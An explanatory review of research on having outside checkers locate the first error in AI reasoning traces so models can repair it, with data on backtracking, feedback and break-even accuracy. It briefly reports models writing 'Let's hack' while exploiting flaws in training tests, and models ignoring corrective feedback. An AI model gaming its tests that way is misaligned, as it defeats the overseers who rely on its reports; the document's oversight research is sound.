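# Using outside checkers to locate errors in AI reasoning while the model does the repair

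## Detecting, locating and repairing an error in a model's reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written sequence of steps that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces on the way to an answer. One mistake in a trace can make every later step that depends on it wrong. Since 2023, researchers have explored having a checker outside the model identify the first wrong step and having the model rewrite the trace from there. The aim is to make good use of human checkers' time, since few people can check difficult AI work and they are slow compared with the systems that produce it.

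### Why overseers read traces

Models write out their steps mainly because doing so improves their answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which also gives others a record to read.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the main reason to expect reading a model's reasoning trace to be informative. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text, which works as a kind of scratch memory. In practice, models have written "Let's hack" in their traces while exploiting flaws in their training tests.

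Korbak and colleagues stress that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record. A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and future training may make the written part less readable. These limits matter more for catching bad intentions than for catching mistakes, because whether a written argument is valid doesn't depend on what went on inside the model.

### Why checking time is scarce

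Scalable oversight is the study of how limited judges can supervise AI work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on quantity, or how to make good use of a small amount of human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on ability, and defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one family of proposals, which split a task that people cannot judge into parts that they can, then use the verdicts on the parts to judge the whole. Asking a checker about single steps is a modest version of the same idea.

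Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before experts can no longer understand it. They studied code changes at 224 organizations with open-source AI projects. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share reviewed by at least one other person held steady at about 80%. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% of it on the rest. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention but doesn't prove it, since cleaner code would also draw fewer comments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace.

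In *ProofVerifier* (2026), four undergraduates judged 864 mathematical proofs written by models. Two of them judged each proof, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours in total, or a little over six minutes of human time per proof. Research-level mathematics needs specialist reviewers, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the concern that models can produce candidate solutions, most of them invalid, faster than those specialists can read them.

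### Four jobs in one small example

Checking and correcting a trace involves several tasks that people often confuse. An example from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, helps to distinguish them. They collected 2,186 traces from PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, on simple puzzles, and marked the first mistake in each trace. One puzzle is to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. The model's trace follows.

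1. It notes the first letters: h, p, p and c.
2. It orders the words as far as those letters allow: credulity, then hypochlorite, then ponderosa and phone, still tied.
3. It compares the second letters of the tied pair, o and h.
4. It puts phone before ponderosa, which is right, and then gives the combined order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. Hypochlorite has gone missing.
5. It answers: credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

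The answer is correct and step 4 is wrong.

*Detection* means deciding whether a trace contains an error at all. The simplest method is to compare the final answer with an answer key, and this trace passes that test. Whether the test missed an error depends on what counts as one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls a solution faulty only if its final answer is wrong, and by that standard this trace has no error. Tyen and colleagues record separately whether the answer is correct and whether the logic is correct. Correct answers with faulty steps also occur in harder material. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gathered 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from three leading models. They judged 130 sound and found wrong answers in 83. The other 24 had the right answer but contained a false step, which undermined the case for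 the answer in only two of them.

*Localization* means naming the step at which the error lies, usually the first false step. Here it is step 4. A checker can be good at detecting errors but unable to locate them. Yeadon and colleagues show this with a deliberately crude rule that flags a trace whenever its answer differs from the known one, without reading the steps. The rule cannot name the faulty step, yet it scored 0.888 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments on scalable oversight measure only whether judges reach the right verdict. Far fewer measure whether the judges found the real flaw, because accurate labels for errors in long arguments are expensive to produce.

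*Repair* means producing a corrected trace after someone has reported an error. In the example, one could keep steps 1 to 3, discard the rest and have the model continue from there, which is called backtracking. A good repair would correct the argument by restoring hypochlorite in step 4 and still reach the same answer as before.

A model does not need to detect an error to repair it. Li tested some older models on grade-school word problems that they had got wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, and corrected 27% when told to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%. A model can apparently reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without having spotted the original error.

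The *re-check* then establishes whether the repaired trace is correct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) combines all four jobs in a loop that tests the answer, has the model name its first wrong step, cuts the trace there and regenerates the rest, then tests again. In the paper's example run, the model first cuts at step 10 and still ends up wrong. In the second round it cuts at step 6, which the first round had kept as sound, so re-reading only the new steps would have missed that error.

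A *verifier* checks the trace from outside. It can be a person, another model, or a formal proof checker (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules). An *oracle* is a source of correct labels, such as an answer key, that experimenters have but people in practice normally lack. Oracles provide different amounts of information. In the experiments of Samanta and colleagues, the oracle indicates only that the answer is wrong, and the model must locate the faulty step itself. Tyen and colleagues give the model the step number. Both set-ups count as correction with an oracle.

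### Why annotators stop at the first error

Step 5 of the word-sorting trace is hard to grade because it is true of the four words but does not follow from step 4, which lists only three. Tyen and colleagues' annotators avoid this decision by skipping every step after the first one they mark as incorrect. Later steps may follow logically from the mistake, which makes it unclear whether to count them as correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives a clearer example. A model simplifying a true-or-false expression drops a pair of parentheses in step 2, and steps 5 and 7 are then valid operations on the wrong expression.

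The practice owes much to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. The study labelled each solution only up to its first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with answer-only grading simple. For a wrong solution, both methods show that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where it is. Stopping there also limited the labellers' work. When a solution has no easily checked answer, a labeller must look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether the solution is correct, so labelling up to that point takes little extra work.

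Labelling only the first error doesn't show whether the later steps are correct, so it can miss a second, unrelated error. This suits backtracking fairly well, since backtracking discards the unlabelled steps anyway.

Researchers disagree on what counts as the first error. Yeadon and colleagues use a strict rule, under which it is the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning, even if the falsehood does no harm. For example, if a body falls from height R but step 2 gives the height as 2R, step 2 is the first error, even if a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim during the attempt is. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older definition from Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which the first "significant" error is the first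 step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable until the step is revised. *InT* (2026) counts only errors from which the trace does not later recover. Under that rule, step 4 of the word-sorting trace might well not count, since step 5 puts the missing word back.

Such differences can change scores. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas the test set ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in training, the *LeanPRM* verifier flagged an earlier step than the one labelled in ProcessBench 158, 236 and 379 times. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on that test set to the labelling conventions, but presents this explanation as untested.

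Some researchers do label the steps after the first error. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a later step that merely restates earlier reasoning can still count as correct, while a step that uses the mistake to advance the argument counts as wrong and is given the original error's type. The first-error convention also assumes that a checker can recognise the step that introduced the error, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible inconsistency may appear after that step.

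### The argument for aiming checks at location

Tyen and colleagues found that models that were poor at finding mistakes could often correct them once told which step was wrong. This finding led to the proposal that outside checkers locate errors and models repair them. The proposal depends on four premises.

1. **Models repair located errors well.** Samanta and colleagues find this unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model used to write the trace in the first place. The premise is false if models that know the right step tend to repeat the mistake, or make a new one, about as often as they would without that knowledge.
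2. **Models locate errors badly.** This is a claim about particular models, so it can expire. It is false if a model reading its own trace names the first false step about as reliably as the best available outside checker.
3. **An outside verifier can locate them more reliably.** The premise is false if verifiers overlook the same errors as the model, or if they report so many errors in sound steps that acting on their reports does more harm than good.
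4. **Locating an error costs less than correcting it or redoing the work.** Nie and colleagues separate searching a whole solution for an error from confirming one that somebody has already proposed, and expect the search to be the harder part; localization ordinarily includes that search. The premise is false if the checker must in effect solve the problem to find the faulty step, or if re-checking the repairs uses up the time saved.

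If all four hold, people and tools with limited time for checking should use it to identify the first false step and leave the rewriting to the model.

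## What a model does once it is told where the error is

The evidence for the first premise, that models repair located errors well, begins with experiments that Tyen and colleagues ran in 2023. They measured how often models could find a mistake and, separately, how often a model could correct a mistake once told where it was. Later work supports their main result but explains it in a way less flattering to the models. It also shows how often models mishandle a comment on a faulty answer, which is the more common way to point out an error.

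### Cutting the trace and trying again

The 2,186 traces come from five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap among themselves, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets in the right order (the "Dyck languages" task). Tyen and colleagues asked five models to name the first faulty step in each trace, or to state that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right on 52.87% of traces. Human annotators found the job easy and agreed with one another almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled. When a model checked each step separately and wrote out its reasoning, it caught more mistakes but also reported more errors where there were none.

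For the correction experiment they used PaLM 2, the model that had written the traces. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The model writes a trace at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest continuation.
2. The experimenters look up the first mistake in their labels. If there is none, they leave the trace alone.
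3. They delete the faulty step and everything after it. The model then writes that step again from the original prompt and the steps before the mistake, this time at temperature 1.
4. The new step often comes out identical to the old one, so they draw eight versions and look for one that differs.
5. With the new step in place, the model writes the rest of the trace at temperature 0.

The program uses the error's location only to decide where to cut the trace and which wording of the step to try to avoid on the second attempt. The prompt contains no mention of a mistake.

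Any new attempt will sometimes be right by luck, so Tyen and colleagues repeated the procedure with cuts at random steps. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong for both kinds of cut.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Wrong answers corrected: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
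|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

In four of the tasks, cutting the trace at the true error location corrected roughly twice as many wrong answers as cutting at a random one. In Dyck languages, where the traces are longest and a random cut rarely lands on the error, it corrected three and a half times as many. The right answers that became wrong came from traces like the word-sorting example, which reached the right answer despite a faulty step. Most tasks had only 45 such traces, so a loss of 6.67% is three puzzles.

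Knowing the location clearly helps, but even with perfect locations, 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. That success rate is modest given the title's claim that models can correct their errors. Some of the shortfall may come from the design, which allowed only one cut per trace, so a model that made a new mistake after the cut had no chance to fix it. Tyen and colleagues left repeated rounds to later work.

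To estimate how accurate a checker would have to be, they also simulated one that gives the true location a fixed share of the time and a random wrong location otherwise. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once the simulated checker reached about 60–70% accuracy. Whether that is a net gain also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. They then trained a real checker, a much smaller version of PaLM 2, testing it on each of five tasks after training it on the other four. It was better than the large model at finding mistakes on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the threshold.

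### How much of the repair is only a second try

Samanta and colleagues find such repairs unsurprising because a model that usually sorts words correctly, but made one mistake, will usually sort them correctly when it starts again from a correct beginning. The same reason is an objection to calling these repairs corrections.

The objection barely weakens the case for the proposed division of labour, since an overseer cares whether the trace gets fixed, not what the fixing is called. But if the objection is right, the method should stop working when a model makes the same error nearly every time it reaches a certain point, because cutting the trace there and sampling again will mostly reproduce the error.

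Samanta and colleagues' correction loop, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), helps show how the position of the cut affects correction. The model writes its solution one step per paragraph, and each step makes a single observation, calculation or deduction. Each time the answer is judged wrong, the loop cuts the solution just before the first step that the model itself cannot justify from the problem and the earlier steps. They ran it on eight open-weight models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense.

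With an oracle supplying the verdict, the loop produced a reported "self-correction lift" of 15–31%, depending on the model. Part of that lift must be luck. The oracle ends the loop as soon as an answer is right, and three of the six question sets are multiple-choice, so a model will eventually reach the right answer just by trying each option. A comparison run controls for this by giving the same models the same solutions as continuous text and having them quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. The version with separate steps corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions.

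Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer when the part of the trace before the cut contained no error as when it still contained the original mistake. However, Samanta and colleagues decided which of these prefixes were error-free by a vote among three Claude models, and all three agreed on the exact step of the error in 68% of cases. The comparison also wasn't randomised. The problems on which a model can find its own first error may be easier ones, which it would have corrected more often anyway.

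One example shows how an error carries over when the model regenerates from a later step. The task is to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. A 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family sets the problem up correctly in steps 1 and 2. In step 3 it projects a vector joining the two lines onto a vector perpendicular to them. This method is wrong because there are many such perpendicular vectors, and the result depends on which one the model picks. When told that its answer is wrong, the model places the error in step 4. It regenerates from there, picks a different perpendicular vector, and gets a different wrong answer. It drops the faulty method only when it places the error in step 3. The next attempt uses the standard formula for the distance from a point to a line and gets the correct answer, 7.

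The model did more than fix a slip, since it switched to a different approach. But it had already learned the right formula, and the cut gave it a chance to use it.

Without an oracle, the models have to judge their own answers. In this setting, Thought-ICS corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially correct ones wrong. The models also got worse with each round at recognising the correct answers still in the loop.

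### Revising in response to a comment

Cutting a trace and resampling removes the faulty text from the model's context. More often, people leave the faulty text in place and add a comment, such as "step 4 drops a word". The model must then revise the failed attempt, working out what to change and what to keep. Revision can go wrong in ways that resampling cannot. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) lists three: the model corrupts text that was right, ignores the comment and repeats its mistake, or makes the requested change and then introduces new errors further on. The paper hypothesizes that these failures occur because wrong text accumulates in the conversation, and because feedback arrives as a separate instruction that the model must interpret and match to a place in its answer.

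*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested revision under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answered a question and, if it was wrong, got feedback and tried again for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in view. There were three grades of feedback. The simplest was a bare statement that the answer was wrong. In the next, the solver wrote a comment on its own error after seeing the correct answer. In the best, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the comment, also with access to the correct answer. Both kinds of comment drew on a full worked solution where one existed, and they provided much more than the location of the error because they had to explain which step was wrong and how to proceed. A filter masked the final answer if a comment gave it away.

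Better feedback improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with comments from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than with verdicts alone. Yet every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the good feedback it received. Even the best performers finished 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

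Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the question set, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to take in clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its sorting in 96% of the cases they checked. (The 100% figures come partly from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so they rest on very few errors.)

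The cause remains unknown. Resistance to correction did not correlate with the solver's confidence in its first answer, the number of steps a problem needed, or how familiar its subject was likely to be from training. Different models got stuck on different questions. Raising the temperature a little each round made almost no difference. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but still left the models below the ceiling. This method closely resembles step 4 of Tyen and colleagues' backtracking procedure, which looks for a reasoning step that differs from the original.

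Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, report better results on a different kind of error. They took good answers to 500 demanding user requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one small error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a condition from a database command. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to improve the damaged answers, giving them feedback at different levels of detail. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model fixed.

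| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A description of the problem gave the large model about two thirds of the benefit of full instructions, and the small model about half, so a stronger model needs less detail from the checker. These errors were easy to fix, though, because everything around the planted error was sound and undoing one local edit restored a correct answer. A model's own mistake has usually affected the steps that follow it.

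In the same study's test on complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the small model. These numbers are less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether an issue was resolved.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined the re-check, using cases in which Gemini 3 Flash removed the planted error when it revised with feedback but not when it revised without feedback. When asked which of the two revisions was better, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. On the real conversations, it did so 34% of the time. A re-check that asks a model for its overall preference can therefore discard a good repair, which is a reason to check the repaired step itself.

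### The failed attempt as a bad example

Experiments on AI agents partly explain why a failed attempt can do harm even when a comment next to it describes the error. An agent here is a model that acts through software tools and sees the results. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries a task with its failed attempt still in view. In the best fit to the data, the agent fails at each step 7.1 times as often as it would with a fresh start. Yang recommends clearing the failed attempt before the retry.

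Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the part of the record that leads a model to repeat a failed command. The experiments used six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, to issue commands to simulated office tools. For each failed command, Gumaan compared the model's probability of writing it before the attempt with the probability after the command and its error message were added to the record. Over a fixed set of four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

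To separate the effect of the error message from that of the command, Gumaan replaced the message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the failed command alone accounted for 83% of the increase, because language models tend to copy text that is already in their context. Instructing the model not to repeat failed commands had no useful effect. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase.

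Gumaan also tried Yang's remedy of deleting the failure, and it produced the most exact repeats of any set-up. These agents always took the most likely next command, so deleting the failure returned them to the situation that had produced it, and they did the same thing again. Deleting the failure works if something else changes too. When Tyen and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale, with regenerated steps coming out identical, they raised the temperature and drew several versions.

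A retry can differ from the first attempt because of random sampling or because the model has new information. Samanta and colleagues tested the second option in a variant of their loop. After the faulty steps are cut, the model no longer sees them, but it does see its own earlier notes on why the answer seemed wrong and where it first went astray. This nearly doubled the gain for the two GPT-OSS models, which were the best in the study at judging their own answers, while small models struggled to use the notes. The researchers also compared the variant with two established methods that rewrite the whole answer after a critique, starting all of them from the same initial answers. For every model with at least 14 billion parameters, cutting and continuing matched or beat the rewriting methods. On two of those models, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, rewriting produced almost no improvement.

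Once an error has been located, it seems best to delete the faulty text and keep a description of what was wrong with it. The evidence for this comes from small and mid-sized models. The copying effect weakened with size within each model family Gumaan tested, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to models many times larger.

### Frontier models with feedback

Even large, strong models still often get stuck when they are told only that an answer is wrong. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let frontier models submit answers repeatedly, with an oracle marking each one right or wrong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 64.7% of runs ended in a correct answer, including those that were right the first time, and 30.3% ended because the model repeated an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, 49.5% ended in a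 correct answer and 46.2% ended because the model repeated one.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, giving each up to five attempts at a task with feedback after every failure. Claude Opus 5.5 was used to compare 842 revisions with the feedback that had prompted them. It found that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% addressed none. Many of the revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because the model had broken something that was right before. Some models also resubmitted their previous attempt unchanged. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash did this in 48% of its new attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

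In one case, GPT-5.2 responded to feedback without acting on it. The task cast the model as an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The model answered the question and was then told that it should have declined. In each of four further attempts, it still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, first to painting at live events, then to pet portraits, then to commissions. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt.

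Yen and colleagues also varied what the feedback contained, using tasks that require reasoning from specialist material and are graded against a list of requirements. They measured the share of initially missed requirements that a model met in its best later attempt. The share was 36.5% with independent fresh attempts and 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed. With a written critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements, it was 36.8%, so the critique helped about as much as a fresh attempt. When the critic knew the requirements, the share rose to 73.8%.

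A critic with access to the requirements gives away part of the answer, but so does a human expert who has information the model lacks. On coding tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only whether its code was correct raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts. Yen and colleagues suggest that the model could identify why its code had failed without being told. The same feedback hardly helped two weaker coding models.

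How much feedback a model uses also depends on the subject. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) followed three models as they revised research reports. The models incorporated 58–95% of the first round of feedback in law, but only 20–25% in finance. Further rounds could make the reports worse. The third versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's general-knowledge reports met 23 fewer grading criteria on net.

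None of these experiments gave a frontier model only the number of the faulty step. They tested either a right-or-wrong verdict, which contains less information than a step number, or a critique, which usually contains more.

### Slips, wrong methods and missing knowledge

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent comparison between showing a model where its error is and giving it fuller help, in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They collected failed attempts by two models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at questions from HLE and from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, located the errors and wrote a minimal correction for each. The original model then resumed from just before the error, once without the correction and once with it already in place. The first condition uses only the error's location,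 as in Tyen and colleagues' experiment.

When the models were told only where an error was, they went on to a correct answer about 6% of the time across 2,478 errors. This understates what a good pointer can do, because many of the errors came after earlier mistakes that were still in the text. When the text was cut at the earliest error, the models succeeded about 10% of the time without the correction and about 18% with it. Correcting a randomly chosen error instead gave 11%, which supports looking for the first one. Even the 10% and 18% rates are well below those for most of the 2023 puzzles.

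The difference between the two question sets partly explains why. Giving the models the correction, rather than only the error's location, raised accuracy by 14.78 points on GPQA-Diamond but by only 1.64 points on HLE. The two models normally get more than 89% of GPQA-Diamond questions right, so once past the error they could usually finish the problem. They get only 25–35% right on HLE, where they tended to get past one difficulty and then meet another. Success after a repair depends on whether the model can solve the rest of the problem, as the objection of Samanta and colleagues implies.

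Most of the errors were slips, meaning the model could make the inference but failed to do so in the middle of a long derivation. Li and colleagues turned each faulty decision into a short, separate question that included the necessary premises, and asked the model each question four times. For 84% of the errors, the model answered incorrectly at most once.

Li and colleagues audited 11 of the corrections written for Qwen's attempts at GPQA-Diamond and found only 6 valid. Corrections from an expert might therefore have widened the gap between pointing to an error and supplying a correction.

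A one-word hint can help a model almost as much as a full correction. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to keep a log while searching for a route to a goal. The most common first error was to record a situation as new when the search had already reached it, or the reverse. When the models resumed without help, they completed a faultless log and a working plan in 16.5% of cases. This rose to 44.5% when they were told only which of the two labels was right, compared with 45.4% when they were given the whole correct entry. Because there were only two possible labels, naming the right one amounted to giving the correction. The final plan was sound about 87% of the time with or without help, so the hint improved the record of the reasoning, which matters to an overseer who has to rely on the argument as well as the answer.

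Together, these experiments suggest that telling a model where it slipped is enough for it to fix the slip, as when a word went missing in the sorting puzzle, provided it can solve the rest of the problem. Telling it the location can also be enough when the method is wrong, as with the parallel lines, but only if the reasoning is cut off before the model commits to that method and the model knows a better one.

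Telling a model where its error is does not suffice when the model lacks something it needs to make the repair. Jiang and colleagues invented a form of multiplication that treats ordinary numbers as if they were hexadecimal (base 16). With feedback, both Claude models learned to do normal five-digit multiplication almost perfectly, but no model got past 20% on the invented version in ten rounds, even though the feedback drew on complete worked solutions. Explanations weren't enough here either, partly because the model writing the feedback did not fully understand the rules.

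It is easier to give a model information it lacks than a skill it lacks. In one task from Yen and colleagues, the model plays a strength coach for women. A user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan, and the grading criteria require a refusal that explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused five times, each time citing the netball team as the reason. Marking the faulty sentence would have given the model no new information, because the sentence was reasonable except that it didn't meet a requirement the model had failed to recognize. Someone had to state that requirement in terms the model would act on.

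In such cases the checker has to suggest a repair as well as find the error, and writing that suggestion cannot safely be left to another model. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) tested models on the traces of agents solving mathematical problems. The models could partly locate the errors, but were markedly worse at proposing a usable fix, even when they could explain why a change was necessary. Tyen and colleagues found the opposite, that models were better at fixing errors than at locating them, but the task was different. A model that resumes its own trace only has to make the repair, without telling another model how to do it.

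Even naming the type of error is hard for models. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that take images as well as text. Each chain of reasoning contained one planted error, and the model had to decide whether the error came from misreading the image, misusing outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right in 66.65% of cases, compared with 76–90% for human experts.

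A checker cannot always tell in advance whether an error is a slip or a sign that the model lacks something. The short questions that Li and colleagues put to their models only weakly predicted how much a correction would help. The benefit was 4.9 points for errors that the model kept making in isolation and 3.6 points for the rest. Resampling is a more direct test and at first requires nothing more from the checker. If several fresh attempts from a clean prefix go wrong at the same step, the model probably needs an explanation.

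## When locating an error is worth the checking it costs

According to Premise 4, locating an error takes less effort than correcting it or redoing the work. The downside of searching for errors depends partly on how long the search takes and on how often the model was right to begin with, because repairing a correct answer can break it.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that scalable oversight is more centrally about AIs that take too many actions for people to check thoroughly than about AIs whose actions have flaws no human could understand. He thinks people tend to picture the second case. In the first, people could understand any single action given enough time, but overseers must limit the effort they spend on each one, and that limit determines how subtle a flaw they can catch. A way of locating errors is therefore useful if it improves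 the quality of oversight without requiring more effort, or reduces the effort without lowering the quality.

Shlegeris notes a limit to this view. Some flaws could be so subtle that finding them would take more than a project's whole budget, and it then makes no practical difference whether a larger budget would have let overseers find them. The errors in most experiments on reasoning traces are much less subtle, since annotators find them in minutes.

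### When repair does more harm than good

Let *a* be the share of answers that are already right, *g* the share of wrong answers that a round of repair puts right, and *l* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

On the object-tracking puzzles of Tyen and colleagues, repair after cutting at the true error location corrected a fraction *g* = 0.4392 of wrong answers and spoiled a fraction *l* = 0.0667 of right ones. Tyen and colleagues point out that repair at these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Gains and losses cancel out when the starting accuracy *a* equals *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is about 87%.

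That break-even point is very uncertain because *l* is based on 3 broken answers out of 45. It would have been 95% with one broken answer and 77% with six.

The threshold still applies when the process is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same two rates and assumes they stay constant from round to round. Accuracy then moves towards *g*/(*g* + *l*), whether it starts above or below that value. With the object-tracking figures, a model that starts at 50% reaches 69%, 78% and 82% in the first three rounds and never passes 87%, while one that starts at 99% falls towards 87%.

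### Why better models make false flags matter more

The obvious remedy is to check first whether a trace needs repair at all. Suppose a checker flags a share *r* of the wrong answers (its recall) and passes a share *s* of the right ones (its specificity), and the model retries only what the checker flags. Accuracy afterwards is

*a*[1 − (1 − *s*)*l*] + (1 − *a*)*rg*

With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, the break-even point moves from 87% to about 98%. The model that started at 50% now reaches 67.2%, slightly less than before because the checker misses some errors. The model that started at 99% falls only to 98.7%. Some real checkers are about this accurate on easy material. The verifier in *VeryTrace* (2026), which translates traces into a structured form and checks them step by step, had a false accept rate of 9.7% and a false reject rate of 11.4% on grade-school mathematics. Those rates also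 put the break-even point at about 98%.

This calculation assumes that a falsely flagged trace breaks at the rate *l*, which Tyen and colleagues did not measure. When they used true locations, they cut a trace only if it contained a labelled mistake. Of the 300 object-tracking traces, 260 contained a mistake and 255 had wrong answers, so they probably cut only about five of the 45 traces with right answers. Three of those five broke, and the 6.67% figure is low mainly because they did not cut the other 40.

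Their random cuts are closer to what a false flag does, and they turned between 6.67% and 15.91% of right answers wrong, depending on the task. Even at the highest rate, break-even is about 96%.

A weaker model can do much worse. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and small model that solved only 27.8% of a set of grade-school problems at the first attempt. A detector flagged 540 of its 1,319 answers, and the model then retried each flagged question. The retries fixed 58 of the 473 wrong answers and broke 50 of the 67 right ones, a net gain of eight. If 75% of false flags also broke a right answer in the object-tracking example, break-even would fall to 82%. But Hegde's retries started from the beginning, and a model that usually fails will usually lose a right answer that way, whereas retrying from a late step in a sound trace keeps more of the correct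 work.

Hegde states the condition in terms of the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If retries repair flagged wrong answers at rate *R* and damage flagged right answers at rate *D*, flags help only when precision exceeds *D*/(*R* + *D*). In this experiment, the threshold was 85.9% and the detector's precision was 87.6%.

Precision falls as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same, because there are fewer errors to find and more sound answers to flag by mistake. The table shows rounded results for 1,000 answers, using the checker described above (*r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9) and the object-tracking rates.

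| Accuracy before repair | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 176 | 3 | +172 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 35 | 6 | +29 |
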